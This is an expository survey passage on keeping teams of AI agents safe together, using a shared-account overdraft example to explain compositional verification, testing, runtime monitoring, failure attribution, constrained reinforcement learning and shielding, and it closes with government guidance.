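Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building the combined system. The checker examines each part separately, under an assumption about the rest, and then shows that the other parts make the assumption true. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata*, give an example with a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver:

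1. The sender faces a collision with probability below 0.1.
2. If the probability of a collision is below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
3. If the message is broadcast with probability at least 0.8, the receiver gets it with probability at least 0.7.

The proof rule combines these three results to show that the whole system delivers the message with probability at least 0.7. If each part has 1,000 states, the combined system could have a billion, but each check involves only one part and its assumption.

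Someone still has to find suitable assumptions. *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (2012) notes that some rules for probabilistic systems are incomplete, so they can fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

A failed proof can also reveal a flaw. In the account example, an agent keeps the balance at 30 or more if nobody else spends between its reading and its payment. None of the other agents guarantees this, so the proof fails, and the missing guarantee causes the overdraft.

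Agents often depend on each other, which makes the reasoning circular. Suppose two agents each hold a fork, and each guarantees that it will eventually put its fork down if the other does. These guarantees don't ensure that either fork will be put down. If each agent waits for the other to go first, they deadlock without either breaking its guarantee.

Circular reasoning works if each guarantee depends only on what has already happened. Suppose both agents start out following a rule, and each follows it at the next step as long as the other has followed it so far. Then neither agent ever breaks it, because each step they both follow ensures that they both follow the next. The framework of Mertens and colleagues includes circular rules as well as one-way chains like the one above.

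### Testing the whole team

If a system is too large or too poorly understood to prove correct, its designers can run it many times and look for failures. When each run fails with probability p, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/N, so N runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. Ten thousand such runs give a bound of 0.03%. A system that performs a million tasks a day could meet that bound and still fail 300 times a day.

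Failures that depend on timing are easy to miss. In the account example, suppose an agent with a payment waiting is 100 times as likely to act next as an agent without one. The probability that three agents overdraw the account then falls from 24.7% to about 1 in 10,000, and 10,000 test runs have a 38% chance of finding no overdraft. A tester who delayed the payments would probably find the flaw within a few runs. Those runs would show that an overdraft can happen, but not how often it happens in normal use.

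Testing small groups separately doesn't scale. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Running each triple 10,000 times takes 196 million runs. Even if every run succeeds, each triple could still have a failure rate of 0.03%. Added over all the triples, that comes to 588%, so the results give no useful bound for the whole team. These tests also can't reveal failures that require four or more agents.

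Running all fifty agents together is much more efficient. Ten thousand runs without a failure then bound the team's total failure rate at 0.03%, whichever group might cause the failure. This works only if the test can detect a failure of the whole system and its runs resemble real use. The bound applies only to the conditions tested, so it may no longer hold after someone updates an agent or adds a new one.

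### Raising the alarm from local views

Some failures will get past every check before deployment, so systems also need a way to detect them as they happen. A runtime monitor checks a single run and reports that a rule has been broken, that it can no longer be broken, or that it is too early to tell. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) treats this as a question of what an observer can know. A monitor with a model of the system can work out which runs are consistent with its observations. If all of these runs contain the fault, then the fault has occurred.

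A system is diagnosable if its observer detects every fault within some fixed number of steps, D. This fails only if two runs look the same to the observer even though one has had a fault for D steps and the other has had none. For a given D, a computer can search a finite-state model for such a pair in polynomial time.

With several observers that can't communicate with each other, the corresponding property is called codiagnosability. For each fault, at least one observer must detect it within D steps, but it can be a different observer each time. Each observer runs its own monitor, and the system raises an alarm as soon as any monitor does.

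Two of Bollig's examples, put in terms of lights, show when separate observers can detect a fault. In the first, a fault makes a light flash in front of one of two observers. Whoever sees it knows about the fault, so the system is codiagnosable. The observer who sees nothing can't rule out a fault, because the light may have flashed for the other one. In the second example, a light flashes for one of the observers if the system starts correctly, and a fault produces no flash. When there is a fault, neither observer can raise the alarm, because each sees nothing and the other may have seen a flash. They would know about the fault at once if they could talk.

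The system with three random bits isn't codiagnosable either, because anything one agent sees is equally likely in the safe system and the failing one. The account is easier to monitor, since any agent that reads a negative balance knows something has gone wrong, though only after the money has been spent.

### Pooling the logs

If no local observer can detect a fault, the observers can send their logs to a central monitor. *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (Tripakis and Rudie, 2021) gives an example that we can read as a payment system. Every payment should follow its own approval, but sometimes extra payments go out at the end. One observer logs only approvals and the other only payments. After one approval and two payments, the first observer's log could come from a correct run with one of each, and the second's from a correct run with two of each. Neither observer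 can detect the fault alone, but a monitor with both logs can count more payments than approvals.

Pooled logs aren't always enough to reveal a failure. If one site logs that an agent locked a file and another logs that a second agent changed it, the logs may not show which happened first. Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, called a system jointly observable if the pooled logs always show whether a run was legal. He proved that an algorithm can check whether a system is jointly observable when there is one observer, but that no algorithm can do so for every system with two or more.

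Joint observability fails if some legal run and some illegal run produce the same log at every site. A computer can look for such a pair by trying longer and longer runs. The search eventually finds a pair if one exists, and otherwise never ends. Tripakis proved that no method can settle the question for every finite-state system. A stronger requirement is that for every run, at least one observer can tell on its own whether the run was legal. Tripakis and Rudie show that checking this is decidable.

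The undecidability depends on logs that don't record the relative order of events at different sites. If all the sites number their steps using the same clock, the pooled logs are equivalent to the log of one observer who sees everything any site sees, so the polynomial-time test for a single observer applies. Without a shared clock, the sites can synchronise from time to time. Cabasino, Giua and colleagues give an algorithm that computes when they have to do this so that a coordinator detects any violation immediately.

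### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

When a team of language-model agents fails, developers can use automated failure attribution to find out what to fix. A language model reads the record of the failed run and identifies the agent and step responsible. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several commercial models on the Who&When benchmark, which has short records averaging 9 steps and long ones averaging 29.

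| Model | Right agent, short | Right step, short | Right agent, long | Right step, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |

Guessing at random would pick the right step about 11% of the time on a record of 9 steps and 3% on one of 29, so the models clearly do better than chance. But on the long records, even the best model names the wrong step more than half the time. The percentages imply only 63 short records and 28 long ones, so the gap between 39.3% and 35.7% is a single record.

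Failures are easier to trace when the records include what each agent was given as input. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with all of these inputs. An older set of models identified the responsible agent in 66% of cases and the responsible step in 30%. When the researchers hid the inputs, these figures fell to 56% and 19%. Letting the debugging agent rerun parts of the system raised step accuracy to 33%.

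High scores can also mislead, because many benchmarks create failures by inserting an error into a successful run. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined one set of runs where this process left no written reasoning after the faulty step. Picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Models trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

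On a benchmark with both inserted errors and natural failures, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time scored 65.7% on the inserted errors, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1. On the natural failures, the classifier scored 20.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.5%.

Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small models. With one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the short records, while the model itself found it in at most 14.3% when asked. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode more about the failure than they put in their answers. But the classifiers learned from labelled failures and the prompted models didn't, so part of the gap may come from patterns in the labels.

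Which step was faulty is often a matter of opinion. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts labeled 289 runs and disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think the team should have searched the web first, while another considers it fine to start by writing code. Benchmarks also define the faulty step differently. If one agent makes an error and a checking agent misses it, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, while the fault in Who&When is the earliest error that led to the failure.

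When a combined system fails, there may be no faulty step to find. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this diffuse causation, where the failure can be attributed only to the participating agents together.

Rerunning the failure with one change at a time doesn't reliably show which agents were responsible. If four agents pay at the same moment and the account falls to −20, cancelling any one payment would have prevented the overdraft, so each agent appears fully responsible. If a fifth agent also pays, the balance falls to −50, and cancelling any one payment still leaves it at −20, so none appears responsible.

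*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such interactions with Shapley values. An agent's or step's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, taken over every order in which they could all be added. In the example, each of the four agents gets a quarter of the blame, and each of the five gets a fifth. This divides the blame fairly, but it doesn't show a developer what to repair.

### Measuring the group as a whole

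Another approach is to measure how far a team behaves as a unit. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy, information that several agents provide together but not individually. In the main experiments, each agent in a group of ten GPT-4.1 agents guessed a number, and the group's guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they have to respond differently from each other.

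One of Riedl's tests calculates

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where Vₜ is the group's error in round t, Xₖ,ₜ is how far agent k's guess was from an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information. A positive score means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions can explain. The score can be negative even when there is synergy, because information that several agents share counts once for each of them.

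Across 600 groups, the combined evidence for synergy was very strong, but only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the test at the 5% significance level, no more than chance would produce. The test may therefore be useful for studying a type of team, but it is a poor way to check a particular team.

Riedl also tried prompts that gave the agents different personas and told them to think about what the others might do. These prompts made the agents' roles more distinct and the group's behaviour more predictable, but didn't significantly change how often groups succeeded. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents share) predicted success by itself, but groups did better when they had both. These results come from one simple game, and Riedl acknowledges that the measures based on pairs of agents can miss synergy among larger groups.

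Synergy doesn't show whether a team is safe, either. In the system with three random bits, neither of the first two bits alone gives any information about the third, but together they determine it. The synergy is one bit whether the sum is always even or always odd. A monitor that sees all three agents must also be given the rule that the sum should be even.

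## How can agents be built so that local choices stay safe together?

The four agents overdrew their shared account of 100 even though each checked for a balance of at least 60 before spending 30. A safer design gives each agent a condition it can check alone. If every agent meets its condition, the account can't fall below zero.

### Shares and locks

The simplest condition of this kind is a fixed share. If agent i may spend at most qᵢ in total, the account is safe as long as

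q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ ≤ 100

The agents don't have to exchange messages or even read the balance. But with equal shares of 25, no agent can make a purchase of 30, even if the other three spend nothing. Shares of 30, 30, 30 and 10 allow three such purchases, but the agent with 10 can never make one.

A lock lets only one agent at a time read the balance and spend. If the agents keep their old rule, two purchases bring the balance down to 40, and the next agent to take the lock buys nothing. But they no longer need such a wide margin and can safely spend whenever the balance is at least 30, which allows three purchases.

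The agents now have to wait for each other, and if one crashes while holding the lock, nobody can spend. Releasing the lock after a time limit brings back the original problem. Suppose an agent takes the lock, reads a balance of 40 and stalls. The lock expires, and another agent reads 40 and spends 30. When the stalled agent resumes, it spends another 30 and the account ends at −20. The delayed worker in the AWS outage made the same kind of mistake. To prevent this overspending, the account itself has to check the balance at the moment of payment.

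Suppose each agent needs to make one purchase of 30 with probability one half, independently of the others. The arrangements then compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Most purchases possible | Average purchases | Needed while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shares of 25 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Shares of 30, 30, 30 and 10 | 3 | 1.50 | Nothing |
| Lock, spending only from 60 or more | 2 | 1.63 | A working lock |
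| Lock, spending from 30 or more | 3 | 1.94 | A working lock |

Without messages, the agents' shares must add up to no more than 100, because every agent might spend its full share. Money reserved for one agent then goes unused while another needs it. Communication lets other agents use that money, but makes the agents depend on each other and on the channel. They could also accept some risk. If every agent bought what it needed without sending messages, they would average two purchases per run, but one run in 16 would end with a balance of −20.

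### Limits on average harm

A constrained Dec-POMDP expresses this last option formally. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, define it as a Dec-POMDP with a cost for each agent and a limit d. The team maximises its expected reward subject to

E[total cost over an episode] ≤ d

where the cost at each step is the average of the agents' costs.

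This limits the average cost over many runs, not the cost of any one run. If the cost is the size of the overdraft, letting everyone buy has an expected cost of 20/16 = 1.25, which satisfies a limit of 1.25. So would an overdraft of 12,500 in one run out of 10,000. Only a limit of zero rules out harm in every run, assuming costs can't be negative.

The limit also applies only from the start of the task, so an agent that is usually safe can use up the whole allowance in the few situations where things go badly. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls this behaviour pathological in the single-agent case and adds limits that depend on the history so far.

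Learning methods usually put a price β on cost and adjust it as they go. In Shmueli and Shperberg's method, the price changes after each real episode according to

β ← max(0, β + α(C − d))

where C is the cost of that episode and α sets the size of the step. If the team exceeds its limit, cost counts for more in the next round of training. Most of that training takes place in a learned simulator, which reduces the number of real episodes in which the agents can do harm.

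In battles from the game StarCraft, agents trained with this method lost fewer units than those trained with two existing methods in 23 of 24 tests, given the same amount of real experience. But none of the three methods met a limit of zero casualties, and the new one met only 5 of the 12 higher limits. Raising the penalty for losses isn't a reliable solution either. In one test, the penalty was five times the level at which losses and reward counted equally, and the agents avoided combat and never won a battle.

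### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield is a program that stops unsafe actions before they take effect. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a central shield for a whole team roughly as follows:

1. Write a coarse model of what might happen after each joint action, and mark the unsafe states.
2. Remove the unsafe states, along with any state from which no joint action is certain to lead to a remaining state. Repeat until nothing more drops out.
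3. While the agents run, allow any joint action that is certain to lead to a remaining state.
4. Replace any other joint action with a safe one, changing as few agents' actions as possible.

The repetition in step 2 matters when danger develops over time. A car heading for a cliff may still be on solid ground when it becomes too late to brake, so the shield has to act before then.

The team is guaranteed never to enter an unsafe state, during training or afterwards, whatever the agents learn, but only if the model includes everything that can happen. The model doesn't need probabilities or rewards, so it can be much simpler than the one a planner would need.

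ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested this with two robots on four grid maps. The robots never collided when the shield was used, whereas the same learning method without it led to some collisions on every map. Penalties for collisions were a poor substitute, since on two maps independent learners facing high penalties no longer learned to reach their targets.

The central shield becomes exponentially harder to compute as agents are added, and the researchers couldn't build one for more than two robots on these maps. So they tried factored shields, each covering a 3 × 3 block of the grid. A robot can cross into another block only if both blocks' shields allow it, and otherwise stays put. This also prevented every collision, including in tests with four agents.

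They conclude that shielding doesn't compromise the quality of what the agents learn, but their results on one map suggest otherwise. The average reward there was 73.94 with the central shield and 37.96 with the factored ones. The robots with factored shields took only 1.6 more steps, so delays at the borders can't explain the gap. They may have hit walls more often, since each hit loses 10 points.

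### Giving each agent its own shield

Central and factored shields require the planned actions of several agents as input, which agents can't provide without a communication channel. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) splits a central shield into one for each agent. For every situation, the algorithm starts with a single safe joint action and tries to add actions for each agent in turn. It keeps a new action only if every resulting combination is safe and every agent can still work out what its shield should do next.

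The shared account shows what this loses. Suppose all four agents see the current balance, and at each step each can either buy something for 30 or wait:

| Balance | Joint actions a central shield allows, out of 16 | Most that separate shields can allow |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 8 |
| 70 | 11 | 4 |
| 40 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

At 100, a central shield only has to prevent all four agents from buying at once, while separate shields have to make one particular agent wait even when no other agent is trying to buy.

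The loss is much smaller when agents rarely compete for the same thing. In the robot grids, the central shield allowed 23.30 joint actions on average and the separate shields allowed 22.07. Neither kind of shield consistently led to higher rewards, and no robots collided under either.

This works only if all the agents have the same safety-relevant information. The model must also be accurate, which is hard even for a small grid. Melcer and colleagues say they wrote several versions, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones.

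*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) extends the method to agents that see different things. No algorithm can solve this problem in every case, so the paper's algorithm sometimes fails even when suitable shields exist.

In one test, two agents move around a dark 6 × 6 grid. They must move at every step and can see only adjacent squares unless one turns on a flashlight, which then takes several steps to recharge. When recharging took five steps, the agents scored 81.6 with a central shield, 56.0 with separate shields that remembered one earlier step, and −20.6 with separate shields that had no memory. Without a shield, they scored 83.5 but broke the safety rule about five times per 100 episodes.

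Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measure how much a shield's caution can cost. Each agent's shield keeps track of the situations that fit what the agent has observed, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. On a crowded 4 × 4 grid, agents moved at random among the actions their shields allowed:

| Agents | How far each can see | All reach their targets, cautious shield | All reach their targets, permissive shield | Permissive shield finds no safe action |
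|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two cells | 5.1% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | One cell | 5.5% | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | Own cell only | 4.6% | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | Two cells | 0.9% | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | One cell | 0.6% | 25.6% | 41.4% |

Neither shield allowed a collision. The cautious one often prevented collisions by making agents stay where they were, so they hardly ever reached their targets. The permissive one let agents move, but sometimes there was no action it could guarantee to be safe. A design that relies on such a shield still has to specify what an agent does in that case.

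### Relying on each other's promises

Some local shields are possible only if an agent can assume something about the others. In a line of cars, a car can keep its distance from the one in front, but it can't stop the one behind from hitting it. A car that has been hit may be unable to avoid the next collision. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) compute each car's shield on the assumption that the car behind won't hit it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. This method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, also helps to verify large systems. For three cars and a simplified version of the rule, computing the shields took 3 seconds, compared with 78 minutes for a central shield.

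The best policy without shields kept the cars closer together, which was the goal of the task, but it did so by putting them at risk of a crash. It scored 16,854, compared with 26,435 for the best shielded policy, where lower is better.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) also allows promises that depend on each other in a circle. In its simplest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the result is unsafe only if both choose 1. If each agent must be safe whatever the other does, both have to choose 0. If the second agent promises to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1, which earns the most in this example.

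Melcer and colleagues' method can also leave one agent free to choose 1, but it might pick the wrong agent. Adalat and colleagues first compute sets of promises that are certain to keep the team safe, and the agents then learn which set earns the most reward. In another task, two agents hold doors open while a third runs through. The runner can safely enter only if the others have promised to stay in place until it reaches the goal. In three of the six test environments, including this one, no ordinary factored shield could enforce the chosen safety rule. However, the search takes a lot of computation. In the largest tests, it considered up to 12,001 sets of promises and certified at most 390.

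All these guarantees require a finite model of what can happen, which nobody has for language-model agents working on the open web. *VACS* (2026) instead gives each language-model agent a shield that checks a list of candidate actions. The shield can block candidates that break a stated rule, but it can't ensure that the list contains a good one. The method also assumes that the other agents obey their own shields.

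### Design choices and their costs

Agents are easier to keep safe when they affect each other less. Separate accounts rule out a shared overdraft, but they leave money idle, just as fixed shares do. Some rules can't be loosened this way because whether one agent's choice is safe always depends on what the others choose. For example, if the number of agents choosing an action must always be even, separate shields have to fix every agent's choice in advance. With four agents, this allows only one of the eight safe combinations.

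A shared record of planned payments would give each agent some of the information it lacks. But two agents might check the record at the same moment, find no planned payment, and both add one. Checking and writing therefore have to be a single step that no other agent can interrupt, which amounts to a lock.

Explicit protocols are easier to check than conventions that agents learn together, and a designer can give the same protocol to agents built by different people. A protocol still fails if someone changes the team without updating it. For example, if four agents split a limit of 100 equally and a fifth joins with its own share of 25, the shares add up to 125, even though every agent follows its instructions.

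Agents also need a safe default for when messages don't arrive. An agent that can't confirm a payment can usually withhold it, and a robot can often stay where it is. But stopping isn't always safe. A car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind, and the agents in the dark grid can't stop. If every agent waits for a message that never comes, they may deadlock.

A central coordinator avoids many of these problems because it can approve one payment at a time. But if it fails, all the agents have to stop. Adding backups brings back the problem of keeping several decision-makers consistent. The AWS outage, for example, began with a clash between redundant workers.

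Combining a coordinator with fixed shares limits the damage if the coordinator fails. Suppose each of the four agents holds 10 and the coordinator controls the other 60. While the coordinator works, three agents can each combine 20 from it with their own 10 to make a purchase of 30. If it fails, every agent can still spend what remains of its own 10. The account stays safe as long as the coordinator deducts money before telling an agent to spend the money. If that message gets lost, the money stays unused until someone sorts out the records, but nobody can spend it twice.

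### Official guidance

The Australian AI Safety Institute's 2026 guidance, *When AI agents interact*, warns that a collection of safe agents isn't necessarily a safe system, so testing each agent separately isn't enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. An organisation that governs every agent can set the rules for the whole system, but when agents from different organisations interact, failures may arise that no single organisation's controls can address.

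For systems run by one organisation, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends simulations, attempts to provoke failures, and tests in which the possible harm increases in stages. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have also published joint guidance on AI agents in critical infrastructure and defence. According to ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, the guidance highlights cybersecurity risks. Agents need protection from attackers, but that wouldn't have prevented the overdraft, which involved no attacker.

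Shields that rely on promises are hardest to use across organisations, because one organisation can't make another's agents keep their promises. Whoever controls a shared resource can still enforce limits on its use. For example, a bank that refuses overdrafts can stop agents from overdrawing a shared account, no matter who built them, but it can't ensure that they pay the most important bills first.
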